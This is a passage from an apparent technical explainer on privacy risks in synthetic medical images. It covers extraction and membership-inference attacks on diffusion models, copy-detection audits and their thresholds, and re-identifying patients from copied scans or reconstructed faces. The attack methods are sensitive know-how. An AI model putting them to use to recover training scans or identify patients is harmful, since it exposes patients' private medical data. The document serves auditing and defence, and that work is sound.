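Suppose that for one value in the latent the base model predicts 0.2 and the fine-tuned model 0.5. With $w=3$, the attacker uses 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, which continues in the direction in which fine-tuning moved the prediction. If the attacker knows the training caption $y$, the formula compares the fine-tuned model with the caption to the base model without it:

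$$\epsilon_q\approx\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,y)+(w'-1)\big(\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big)+k\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

The derivation implies that the correction $k$ should not be negative, but −0.02 usually worked best. The blend therefore only roughly describes fine-tuning, and the evidence for the attack comes from its results.

The attacker generates 50 images for every training image and links pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A program raises the threshold until the number of groups of mutually linked images equals the assumed number of training images, then keeps the most central image of each group. Each image took 3.4 seconds to generate on an A100 graphics processor, so generating the images to attack a training set of five takes about 15 minutes, not counting the grouping. Holding both models in memory took about 16 gigabytes instead of 12.

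Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 30 sets of 4 to 6 photographs of an object and 20 sets of 10 paintings by one artist. They used either LoRA at rank 64 or DreamBooth without its second loss term, which amounts to ordinary fine-tuning of the whole U-Net. All images in a set had the same short caption, and the DreamBooth models trained on each image 200 times. The table shows the percentage of training images recovered, as measured by a similarity score designed for copy detection. A score above 0.7 counts as a strict match and one above 0.6 as a loose match.

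| Fine-tuning set and method | Plain prompting: strict / loose | Exaggerated prompting: strict / loose | FineXtract: strict / loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, DreamBooth | 3% / 11% | 15% / 36% | 25% / 45% |
| Objects, LoRA | 0% / 2% | 1% / 5% | 4% / 18% |
| Paintings, DreamBooth | 0% / 1% | 3% / 11% | 6% / 22% |
| Paintings, LoRA | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 1% / 5% |

Both baselines used only the fine-tuned model, with the same number of images and the same grouping. "Exaggerated prompting" is the usual practice of amplifying the difference between predictions with and without the prompt. FineXtract did better in every setting, so access to the base model helps the attacker. The abstract's figure of about 20% in most cases is consistent with the rate of loose matches. The strict rate exceeded 6% only for DreamBooth on objects, where it amounted to roughly one photograph per set.

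The attack also worked on ten models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. FineXtract produced strict matches for 13% of the DreamBooth models' training images and 2% of the LoRA models'.

Extraction depended heavily on the caption. In a test on four artists, the loose rate was 35% with the full caption and zero with an empty one. Keeping the caption secret offers only partial protection, because fine-tuning changes some weight matrices in directions that depend on the caption's words. Wu and colleagues searched for words that fitted those changes and usually recovered the artist's name in about two minutes. With the reconstructed captions, FineXtract loosely matched 15% of the images. Longer captions were harder to reconstruct.

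All of these are natural images, such as paintings, pets and toys. Wu and colleagues mention medical images as a reason for concern but did not test any, so the percentages are not estimates for scans. The hospital's 3,000 X-rays, each with its own report, also differ from five photographs with one caption. Extraction succeeded less often as the sets grew, and mixing objects with paintings in one set cut the loose rate from 55% to 18%. However, a rare report can single out one scan, unlike a shared caption. The closest medical equivalent would be a small model fine-tuned on a handful of scans of one rare disease, all with the same prompt.

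### Testing for a scan the attacker already has

Membership inference, such as an insurer's test of a customer's X-ray, uses the error that the model was trained to minimize. Models usually predict added noise more accurately in images from their training set. The attacker therefore adds noise to the candidate scan, has the model predict it and measures the error. In the simplest version, the attacker infers that the scan was in the training set if the error is below some threshold.

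Some images are easy to denoise whether or not the model trained on them. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues trained 16 comparison models on random halves of a collection of small photographs, so about half the models had trained on each image. For each image, they fitted one bell curve to the errors of the models that had trained on it and another to the errors of the rest. They then checked which curve better matched the error of the model under attack.

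The attack also depends on the amount of noise, because training images are hard to distinguish from others when there is so little noise that every image is easy to denoise, or so much that every image is hard. At step 100 of 1,000, the attack identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1%, averaging the error over several noise samples and mirrored versions raised the detection rate from 7% to 44%. These models were trained from scratch, and the attacker had the whole collection from which the training images came. An outsider would need similar X-rays and about 224 GPU-hours to train 16 comparison models, assuming each took 14 GPU-hours, as RoentGen-v2 did.

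Membership inference needs a candidate image to add noise to. It can confirm a suspicion that a known scan was used in training, but it cannot by itself produce an unknown scan, because nobody can try every possible X-ray. However, it puts far more patients at risk than extraction does. Carlini and colleagues found significant leakage for all the images under membership inference, but could extract only a small fraction of them. The most unusual images were the easiest to identify.

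An attacker can also start with only part of an image. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues hid the left half of 100 photographs, had the model fill in each one 5,000 times, and used a membership score to select the ten best attempts for each. These attempts were closer to the original when the photograph had been in the training set.

Withholding the weights does not rule out membership inference. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of synthetic images as a substitute for real data, describe attacks on generators, on synthetic images alone and on classifiers trained on those images. An attacker with only the synthetic images can test how closely they resemble a candidate image. Other attackers also have similar data from another source, and the strongest already know some of the training images. Chung and colleagues assumed the strongest attacker in their benchmark,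 which included chest X-rays. Before comparing two reported success rates, a hospital should therefore check what each attacker knew.

A membership score can also guide extraction when the attacker has no candidate image. In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the score on the model's rough estimate of the finished image during sampling, and adjusted the noisy image to make membership look more likely. At first this mostly produced poor images that the score wrongly rated as likely training images. They then averaged the adjustment over four altered versions of the estimate, such as shifted or partly covered ones. Among 131,072 outputs from a model trained on small photographs, this raised the number of different training images recovered from 18 to 141. Ordinary sampling recovered 26 or 55, depending on the sampler.

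### What an auditor measures

A hospital's own auditor has the training scans, so they can run another kind of test. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz adapt two terms from research on language models. A training image is *extractably memorized* if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt or other conditioning that makes the model produce it. It is *discoverably memorized* if the model can restore it from a noisy version with high probability.

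An auditor who starts from training scans measures discoverable memorization. The indicator *t′* measures this kind of memorization, since it records how much noise the auditor can add to a scan before the model stops returning it. Dombrowski and Kainz describe it this way, but they also call it an estimate of the capacity for extractable memorization. The two converge only near pure noise, where the starting point contains almost nothing of the scan. At lower noise levels, the auditor supplies information that an outsider does not have, so a high score is a reason to investigate but does not prove that anyone could extract the scan.

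An auditor has to run attacks to measure extractable memorization, and the number of images recovered is only a lower limit. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Mei and colleagues recovered 5 or 7 training images with ordinary sampling and 27 with their guided attack, from 250,000 outputs each time. A report of zero extracted images therefore means little unless it includes the attack, the prompts and the number of outputs.

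The auditor can make the test stricter by using the real captions and comparing every output with the training set. Carlini and colleagues made this comparison for models trained on small photographs without captions. Among about a million outputs from 16 models, they found copies of 1,280 different training images, 2.5% of the collection. Such a search also finds copies that appear only once, which an outsider looking for repeats would miss.

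## Deciding whether a synthetic image is a copy

An auditor with 3,000 training X-rays and 5,000 synthetic ones has 15 million pairs to compare, far too many to inspect by eye. A program can narrow them down by giving each pair a similarity score $R$. It flags a synthetic image $\hat x$ if the best match in the training set $\mathcal X$ scores above a threshold $\delta$:

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal X}R(x,\hat x)>\delta$$

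$R$ determines which kinds of copy the program can detect, while $\delta$ determines how many copies it misses and how many new images it wrongly flags as copies.

Studies differ in what they count as a copy. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, include rotated and flipped versions of a training scan and versions with slightly different contrast. Scardace and colleagues separate exact duplicates, in which every anatomical structure matches, from near-duplicates, which differ in places but still recognisably show the same anatomy. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025), in *LCMem*, also look for new images of a training patient, as if the patient had come back for another scan.

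Audits can report either the number of synthetic images that are copies or the number of different training images that the generator copied. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) gives both.

### Comparing pixels

The simplest measure is the pixel distance that Carlini and colleagues used to score their extraction attack. It works well if the copy lines up exactly with the original. Turning a scan by a few degrees moves every edge, so a rotated copy may be as far from its original, in pixel distance, as another patient's scan is.

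The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in both images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images. Scardace and colleagues cite evidence that SSIM changes little when a brain scan loses quality, which helps detect copies that the generator has blurred. But SSIM has the same weakness as pixel distance when the anatomy has moved. It is also slow, with about 200 million comparisons taking 90 minutes on a graphics processor and nearly 48 hours in a single ordinary process.

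### Comparing embeddings

A detector that uses embeddings runs each image through a network only once to produce a short list of numbers, then compares these lists, usually by cosine similarity. The copies it misses depend on the network's training.

SSCD, a common choice for detecting copies made by diffusion models, is a network trained to match an image with edited versions of itself. It tolerates many edits but isn't designed to link two different X-rays of the same patient. Its developers also trained it on everyday pictures, which vary much more than chest X-rays do, so its embedding may not capture the small differences between patients.

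A network pretrained on medical images can also be a poor copy detector. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a network pretrained on MRI to detect altered training slices planted among other brain, knee and spine slices. They measured the AUC, the chance that a planted copy scores higher than a slice that is not a copy (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 1.00 for copies with added noise or changed brightness, but fell to 0.87 for rotations of 3 degrees, 0.76 for 5 degrees and about 0.73 for mirror images.

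Dar and colleagues instead train a network on the same scans as the generator. They use contrastive training, which needs no labels because it pulls together the embeddings of a scan and an altered version of it, and pushes apart those of different scans. To check the results, a person labelled 100 training scans and their closest synthetic images. Across four types of scan, the network detected 81% to 100% of the copies and correctly classified 86% to 95% of the other images as not copies. However, the person examined only the pairs that the network had ranked closest, so if it matched a training scan with the wrong synthetic image, a real copy elsewhere in the set would not have counted as a miss.

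Other networks learn from patient labels to match X-rays of the same patient, even when they were taken years apart. The original chest X-ray identity network was a Siamese network, which processes two images with the same weights and predicts whether they show the same patient. ArcFace, a method from face recognition, trains a network to classify images by patient and then uses its embeddings to compare images. Such networks can recognise a training patient in a synthetic image even if it doesn't copy a particular scan. But developers usually train them on clean images, and blur, noise or compression can make them miss even an obvious copy.

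### A benchmark on brain MRI

Scardace and colleagues tested several of these measures in September 2026. They trained a latent diffusion model on 2,195 brain MRI slices and encouraged copying by adding 1 to 15 duplicates of each slice, training for a long time and giving every slice a unique caption. They generated 65,850 images with the model. Three experts labelled 8,780 pairs of real and synthetic slices as unrelated, near-duplicates or exact duplicates, and disagreed on very few.

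The study also introduced a detector, DeepSSIM++, which improves on DeepSSIM, from *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*. The network learns to predict what the SSIM of two slices would be if they were aligned. For each training pair, a program aligns the slices and calculates their SSIM. It then rotates, shifts, flips or otherwise alters both slices at random, and the network learns to give them embeddings whose cosine similarity equals that SSIM. After training, the network can compare slices without aligning them. A score above 0.76 indicates a near-duplicate, and 0.92 or more indicates an exact duplicate.

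The table shows results for aligned pairs and for pairs with random flips, small rotations and contrast changes. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each label, then averages the three scores.

| Detector | Macro F1: aligned / altered | Exact duplicates found: aligned / altered |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 82% / 31% | 84% / 2% |
| SSIM | 94% / 30% | 78% / 0% |
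| SSCD | 66% / 42% | 50% / 3% |
| Contrastive network of Dar and colleagues | 29% / 29% | 2% / 1% |
| DeepSSIM | 68% / 67% | 91% / 83% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 85% / 81% | 69% / 58% |

SSIM was the best measure for aligned slices but nearly useless for altered ones, while DeepSSIM++ performed almost as well on altered slices as on aligned ones. DeepSSIM++ found fewer exact duplicates than its predecessor because it labelled more of the borderline cases as near-duplicates. This matters less for a release decision, since a near-duplicate is also a reason to hold an image back. Based on the reported rates, DeepSSIM++ labelled about 9% of all near and exact duplicates as unrelated. It completed the 200 million comparisons in about five seconds.

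The contrastive network's result is hard to reconcile with Dar and colleagues' result. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, since Scardace and colleagues tuned the thresholds for SSCD and pixel distance but kept the contrastive network's original rule. The threshold can't explain all of the difference, because even at a 5% false alarm rate the network would have found only 23% of the exact duplicates in aligned pairs. Dar and colleagues also used different data, mostly whole 3D scans. A hospital should not assume that either result applies to its own scans.

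DeepSSIM++ also had an advantage in this benchmark because its training and test pairs, though different, came from the same real slices and the same generator. It could perform worse on another hospital's scans, and Scardace and colleagues warn that the thresholds may need recalibration.

Thresholds taken from other studies performed poorly in the same benchmark. The detector labelled every pair an exact duplicate when it used the pixel-distance thresholds published in *SIDE*. DeepSSIM's macro F1 on aligned pairs fell from 68% to 41% with its own published thresholds.

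### Taking a threshold from held-out scans

Scans that the generator did not train on show how similar two scans can be without copying. Dar and colleagues use them to set the threshold:

1. For each training scan, find the most similar held-out scan and record the score.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these scores as the threshold.
3. Count a training scan as memorized if any synthetic image scores above the threshold when compared with it.

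*The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* still used this percentile in November 2026. It sets the threshold so that 5% of training scans have a held-out match above it, although no held-out scan is a copy. If a generator made only new images, as varied as real scans and as numerous as the held-out ones, the audit would still report about 5% of the training set as memorized.

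False matches become more likely as the number of synthetic images grows. Dar and colleagues measured this with scans that the generator had never trained on, so any scan flagged as memorized was a false match. For X-rays, the share flagged rose from 3.8% with 5,000 synthetic images to 5.9% with 10,000 and 9.5% with 20,000. For brain MRI, it rose from 1.2% with 500 images to 4.6% with 2,000. They conclude that the method suits smaller synthetic datasets.

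The number of held-out scans also affects how many false alarms the detector raises. For knee MRI, Dar and colleagues had 226 held-out scans but generated 904 images, the same as the number of training scans. Each training scan therefore had four times as many chances of a false match as the threshold allowed for. If the chances are independent, up to $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%, of the training scans could be false alarms. In the manual check of the knee scans, the detector had wrongly flagged 9% of the non-copies from one generator and 15% from another. An auditor can avoid the problem by using equal numbers of held-out and synthetic images, or can account for it by estimating the false alarms and reporting them next to the count.

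### Comparing one image with a whole archive

Developers often test a detector on pairs, half of them true matches. An auditor has to compare each synthetic image with every training scan, so even a tiny error rate per pair adds up. With 100,000 training images and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 pairs, each new synthetic image has ten false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

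$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

where $p$ is the false-alarm rate per pair and $N$ the number of training images. In this example, $P$ is above 99.99%, so the detector would flag practically everything.

The largest training set in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues has 122,825 images. To limit false alarms to 5% of new images, $p$ must be about 4 in 10 million for that set, compared with about 170 in 10 million for the hospital with 3,000 X-rays. A threshold that suits a small archive is therefore too low for a large one.

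Real comparisons are not independent. An X-ray of an ordinary chest resembles many others, so false matches cluster on some images, and fewer images have a false match than the formula predicts. Measuring the rate directly is safer. Dombrowski and colleagues compare each held-out image with the whole training set, record its best score, and choose the threshold that only 5% of these best scores exceed. This one-vs-all threshold must be reset whenever the training set grows.

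Dar and colleagues' rule takes the best held-out match for each training scan, so it does not directly control how many new synthetic images the detector flags. If the training set is ten times as large as the held-out set, then by the formula above the detector wrongly flags about 40% of new images.

A filter can therefore score very well on image pairs and still fail in use. In *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive networks on patient labels from MIMIC-CXR and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. The filter reached an AUC of 0.9993 on pairs, but it flagged 84% of real X-rays from patients who were not in the training set, or 77% when it compared latents instead of pixels. They conclude that the filter treats harmless similarities between patients as privacy risks.

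Many of the filter's correct flags were for the wrong reason. When Koeken and colleagues tested X-rays of patients who had other scans in the training set, the latent version flagged 76%. But only 9% scored above the threshold when compared with scans of the same patient, so most were flagged because they resembled someone else's scans. The filter also missed real copies. Koeken and colleagues prompted RoentGen with its training captions, and 8,656 of the resulting images matched the patient whose caption they had used. The filter passed 775 of these, including many visibly close to the training scan.

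### Detecting copies and patients with one network

LCMem, which Dombrowski and colleagues first posted in December 2025 and have since revised, is meant to recognise both copies and patients. They first train a network, the teacher, on clean latents with patient labels, so that images of the same person get similar embeddings. They then train a copy of it, the student, to give rotated, blurred, noisy or compressed images the same embeddings that the teacher gives the clean versions. The student learns to ignore these changes while keeping most of what the teacher learned about identity.

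They tested it on two chest X-ray collections, chest CT slices, photographs of skin lesions and one non-medical dataset of celebrity faces. All detectors used a one-vs-all threshold that flags 5% of new images. The alterations were severe, such as a 30-degree rotation, doubled brightness or heavy JPEG compression. The table shows the average percentage that each detector found.

| Detector | Altered copies | Other images of the same person | Altered images of the same person |
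|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 40.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Perceptual hash (a 64-bit fingerprint of the image) | 56.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| SSCD | 48.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Contrastive, without patient labels | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Siamese identity network | 0.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| ArcFace, best version | 43.0% | 44.4% | 6.3% |
| LCMem teacher | 48.1% | 49.6% | 13.4% |
| LCMem student | 69.6% | 43.3% | 20.6% |

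No version of the Siamese network recovered more than 7.0% of the same-person pairs, although the version in the table had an AUC of 0.948. The AUC compares a true pair with a random pair of strangers, whereas the threshold depends on the closest lookalikes in an archive of thousands. The contrastive network without patient labels did as badly as it had in the brain MRI benchmark. SSIM did much better than it had on altered brain slices, probably because only one of the six alterations, rotation, moved the anatomy.

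The averages don't show how much the results differ between datasets. The LCMem student found 95.6% of altered copies in MIMIC-CXR but only 2.6% among the skin photographs, where the simple hash found 50.8%. A clinic that wants to release synthetic skin images would therefore do better with the hash. The student's AUC for skin was 0.97, so the difficulty was again in comparing images with the whole archive. Excluding the faces lowers the student's average for copies to 65%, compared with 54% for the hash.

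Lowering the threshold catches more copies but also raises more false alarms. At a threshold that rejects 90% of new images, the student model detected 99.7% of altered copies in MIMIC-CXR and 67% of those in the skin collection. Comparing one image with all 122,825 faces took 1.3 milliseconds, so such a strict filter adds work mainly because it requires generating ten images for each one it keeps.

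These tests used real images that a program had altered, and a generator's copies can differ from their originals in other ways. Two experts graded 50 synthetic X-rays that the detector of Dar and colleagues had flagged as copies. One expert noted minor structural differences, such as missing small vessels, in 38 of them and the other in 31, and each rejected six as not copies. The rates in the table may therefore not hold for copies that a generator produces.

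### Measuring how unusual the closest match is

A fixed similarity score means different things in different parts of an archive, because a typical scan has many close neighbours and an unusual one has few. Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *RELICT-NI*, a framework for finding copies in synthetic brain scans, allow for this with a ratio:

$$r(\hat x)=\frac{M(\hat x,x_1)}{\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}M(\hat x,x_i)}$$

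Here $M$ is a distance and $x_1,\dots,x_{50}$ are the 50 closest training scans, nearest first. If the nearest scan is at a distance of 2 and the average distance is 10, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests a copy. A ratio near 1 means the nearest scan is hardly closer than many others.

RELICT-NI calculates the ratio from voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) and from the embeddings of a pretrained medical network. It also compares the outlines of important structures, such as a bleed or an artery, without using the ratio. Two senior raters judged 50 synthetic scans from each of two generators, and their judgments served as the correct answers.

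One generator was trained on 774 head CT scans from 387 patients with bleeding in the brain, and the raters judged 45 of its 50 synthetic scans to be copies. With a suitable threshold, every voxel and embedding measure separated these perfectly from the other five. The embedding ratio was at most 0.11 for the copies and at least 0.39 for the other scans. Aydin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25, which flagged 905 of another 1,000 synthetic scans. This proportion is close to the raters' 90%, but five non-copies are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

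The other generator made MR angiograms, which show the arteries at the base of the brain. The raters found 5 copies among 50, and no threshold on any measure separated them from the rest. Comparing artery outlines worked best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for copies and non-copies) of about 0.8. Aydin and colleagues suggest that the copies resembled the originals in how their vessels branch, which voxels and embeddings do not fully capture.

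The raters may also have missed some copies, because they compared each synthetic scan only with the training scan that had the smallest voxel error. For all 50 synthetic angiograms, the closest training scan depended on which measure was used, so the raters may never have seen the original of a copied scan.

### Checking the detector

A count of zero copies is informative only if the detector can find copies in the same kind of scan. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) therefore includes positive controls, which are exact copies and copies with slight rotations, flips or contrast changes. The hospital could likewise add altered training scans to its synthetic set and report how many the detector finds. The same study also keeps the patients in the training and held-out sets separate. A held-out scan from a training patient could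 raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss real copies.

It also uses three separately trained networks, which reduces the effect of chance in training on the results. Koeken and colleagues trained ten filters that differed only in their random seed and applied them to 100,000 synthetic images. The ten agreed on whether to flag an image in fewer than half of the cases. For 72,466 images, no two of the latent filters linked the image to the same training patient.

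A hospital that set aside a random part of its archive before training can also run a statistical test. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, compare how many synthetic images nearly duplicate a training image with how many nearly duplicate a held-out one. They then repeatedly shuffle the "training" and "held-out" labels and recalculate the difference. If the model has copied nothing, the real difference should look like the shuffled ones, so a difference larger than almost all of them is evidence of copying. Among 24 generators of small photographs that copied essentially nothing, this test flagged none, while a test based only on whether the nearest real image came from the training set flagged seven.

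Majhi and Bagchi tested whether a model had memorized individual training images by generating pictures from each image's caption and checking whether they resembled that image more than random images. This wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorized, because a picture generated from a caption will usually resemble the image the caption describes. The same would happen with an X-ray generated from a report of a large effusion. A fairer test would compare an image's similarity score with the scores of other captioned images that the model has not memorized, with pictures generated in the same way.

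A dataset can contain copies even when a test for them gives no significant result. One of Majhi and Bagchi's models produced 24 copies among 500 images, but a refined version of their test gave a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Whatever the test result, someone should look at the closest pairs before release.

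## Linking a copied scan to a named patient

A copy in a synthetic dataset carries no name. To find out whose scan it is, an attacker depends on a chain of four steps:

1. The generator outputs a copy of the patient's scan.
2. The copy keeps anatomy that distinguishes this patient from other people.
3. The attacker holds something with the patient's name on it to compare with the copy, such as an older scan or a photograph.
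4. The comparison picks out the right person among all the candidates.

The chance of linking a copied scan to a named patient is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a generator copies X-rays from 30 of the hospital's 3,000 patients. If someone has a named X-ray of one of the 3,000, picked at random, there is a 1% chance that the generator copied that patient. If their software recognises 90% of copies, their chance of success is 0.9%. But a neighbouring clinic with named X-rays of a third of the hospital's patients could identify about nine of the 30 using the same software. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many named scans the attacker has. It is also higher than average for patients with rare conditions, because their scans are more likely to be copied.

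*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linkage from re-identification. Linkage establishes that two records belong to the same person, who may remain unknown. In re-identification, the attacker makes the same comparison but also knows whose record one of them is. A study that links anonymous scans therefore measures steps 2 and 4, but not how easily an attacker could obtain a named scan for step 3.

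### Verification and search in chest X-rays

Verification means deciding whether two scans show the same person. Search means looking through an archive for other scans of the person shown in one scan. An insurer that wants to know whether a particular synthetic X-ray shows a particular customer needs verification, but most attackers would have to search.

Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, tested both verification and search on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. For verification, they trained a Siamese network on 800,000 pairs of X-rays, and in half of the pairs both X-rays came from the same patient. For search, they trained a second network to compute embeddings and ranked the other X-rays by their distance from the query X-ray. The test patients were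 not in the training data. They also ran both networks, without further training, on Stanford's CheXpert collection and on a collection of COVID-19 images from many sources.

| Collection | Verification: AUC | Same-patient pairs recognised | Pairs of strangers wrongly matched | Search: closest X-ray is the same patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.994 | 92.9% | 1.8% | 99.6% |
| CheXpert | 0.987 | 92.5% | 3.7% | 94.4% |
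| COVID-19 collection | 0.976 | 85.8% | 2.2% | 88.2% |

A wrong-match rate of 1.8% is low enough for checking one suspected match, but searching one image from each of 30,805 patients would produce about 550 false matches. The search network avoids this by keeping only the closest image. It also works on higher-resolution images (1,024 pixels per side instead of 256).

Searching an archive for a copied scan always returns a closest image, even if the patient isn't in the archive. To reject these false matches, the attacker needs a one-vs-all threshold. With such a threshold, even the best identity network that Dombrowski and colleagues tested found only about half of the other images of the same person.

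The networks performed well despite ordinary differences between two X-rays. One version of the verification network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New diseases and a switch between front and back views made almost no difference. Lower resolution also had little effect, as the closest match was still correct for 99.5% of X-rays at 512 pixels per side, the size of the images many fine-tuned generators produce, and for 97.6% at 224 pixels. Heat maps suggest that the networks relied on the ribs, collarbones and outlines of the lungs and heart, which a close copy would reproduce.

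Packhäuser and colleagues suspect that noise patterns, or the way one hospital anonymised its images, made X-rays of the same patient easier to match. A copy from a generator might lack these traces. The lower results on the two outside collections are a better guide for a hospital than the 99.6%, although the COVID-19 images contain visible markers and dates that could also have helped. *Channel and Spatial Attention in Chest X-Ray Radiographs* describes a later network that identified 98% of people in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, which also published ChestX-ray14, and 96% in CheXpert.

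### Matching brains

Chauvin, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroimage signature from salient keypoints is highly specific to individuals*, compared 7,536 three-dimensional MRI scans of 3,334 people from four public research collections. They first removed the skull and face from each scan. A program then located about 2,000 keypoints per scan, which are small regions with a distinctive pattern, such as the edge of a cortical fold. The similarity of two scans is the share of keypoints that they have in common:

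$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets of keypoints. If each scan has 2,000 keypoints and they share 400, the similarity is 400/3,600, or 11%. (The study gives close matches between keypoints more weight than loose ones.) A typical pair of scans of one person had a similarity of about 12%, compared with about 0.01% for two unrelated people. Both figures are converted from average logarithms in the study.

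One threshold separated all the same-person pairs from all the different-person pairs, including identical twins. This perfect separation depends on treating 184 outlying pairs as labelling errors. The researchers inspected the cortical folds in these pairs, consulted the database administrators and concluded that the labels were most likely wrong. Searching all the other scans for matches to one scan took about a third of a second.

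Some of the mislabelled pairs were scans of people who had taken part in two separate studies under different identifiers. An attacker would want to make this kind of link, but it was harder than matching within one collection, as the typical similarity between two scans of the same person fell to about 1%. Nobody had a full list of the people who had joined more than one study. If the method had missed such a person, the two scans would have counted as unrelated, so the results don't show how often the method fails across collections.

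Such matching no longer requires special software. *Simple Image Processing and Similarity Measures Can Link Data Samples across Databases* (2026) reports linking skull-stripped brain MRIs almost perfectly using only standard preprocessing and a similarity measure. Bajar and colleagues used five public encoders, none trained to tell people apart. The riskiest matched up to 99% of scans to the right person in a collection of 69 people and over 90% in a collection of 150. Both collections were small, and every scan had at least one true match in its collection.

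Many generators produce single slices, so a copy from one of them contains much less anatomy than a whole brain scan. Heinrich (2026), in *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice*, tested whether one slice could identify a person in the archive of Jena University Hospital. He took one slice from the latest head MRI of each of 112 people and searched for it among 247,804 slices from other examinations of 5,770 people. With slices through the maxillary sinus (the air space behind the cheekbone), the search ranked the correct person first for 107 of the 112, or 96%. The other three regions he tried gave 91% or more. Matched slices were taken up to 14 years apart. One of the failures was a teenager whose earlier scan dated from the age of 10.

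All 112 people had another examination in the archive, and all the scanners came from one manufacturer, so an attacker with scans from elsewhere would probably do worse. Removing the skull also removes the sinuses. Heinrich tested skull removal on one person's 24 slices, comparing each with slices from that person and from the 20 closest lookalikes. Several slices still matched the right person, but a test on one person doesn't give a success rate.

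These studies compared real scans with each other, but a generator may blur or distort parts of a copy. Their rates are therefore best read as what an attacker could achieve with a very good copy. Scardace and colleagues point out, however, that noise and changes in brightness can alter how a scan looks without removing the anatomy that identifies the patient.

### Matching faces

If the scan covers the whole head, the attacker may need only a photograph. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019) photographed 84 volunteers who had recently had a head MRI. A program reconstructed each person's face from the MRI and rendered it as ten photograph-like images, which Microsoft's face-recognition software compared with the real photographs. The software ranked the correct MRI first for 70 of the 84 people (83%)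 and among the top five for 80 (95%). In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) put the accuracy of Microsoft's software at up to 98% for various brain scans, and add that Microsoft has since restricted access to it.

The volunteers' photographs had only 84 possible matches, all known to be in the study. According to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, looking for a known person in a research sample is notably easier than identifying the owner of an unknown scan from the whole population. Someone who finds a copied scan in a synthetic dataset and has no particular person in mind faces the harder task.

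In *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024) simulated how accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. They started from a later study by Schwarz's group, in which software matched 97% of 157 people from intact scans. After defacing, which removes or blurs the face, the rate dropped to 3% or 10%, depending on the tool. When Schwarz's group filled in the defaced area with an average face, the rate rose to between 28% and 38%. Jwa and colleagues gave each simulated person 1,000 random features and added enough noise to reproduce two of these rates. They based the sizes of the larger candidate pools on census figures for the Pittsburgh area.

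| Candidates | Who they are | Defaced scans | Defaced scans with an average face added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | Participants in the original test | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | Black women aged 25–29 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | Women aged 25–29 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 423,000 | Women aged 20–49 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 865,000 | Adults aged 20–49 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Real faces don't vary like random numbers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The simulation also leaves out intact scans, which are much easier to match. But it shows how much an attacker gains from knowing a patient's age, sex and race, and a synthetic dataset may include these details. RoentGen-v2, for instance, generates X-rays for a requested age, sex and race.

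A hospital can block this route by defacing its scans before training, so that the generator never processes the patients' faces. *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* reports that the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research programme, chose a tool called mri_reface for its fourth phase, mainly because it left the brain unchanged in all the test images. The tool replaces the face with an artificial one. *Red Teaming mri_reface* found that this made it harder to reconstruct the original face with a diffusion model than deleting the face did.

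Defacing doesn't hide the brain. Bajar and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which they could still re-identify 66% to 73% of people from brain features after applying four defacing methods. However, an attacker needs an earlier scan of the person to match brain features, while photographs of most people are easy to find.

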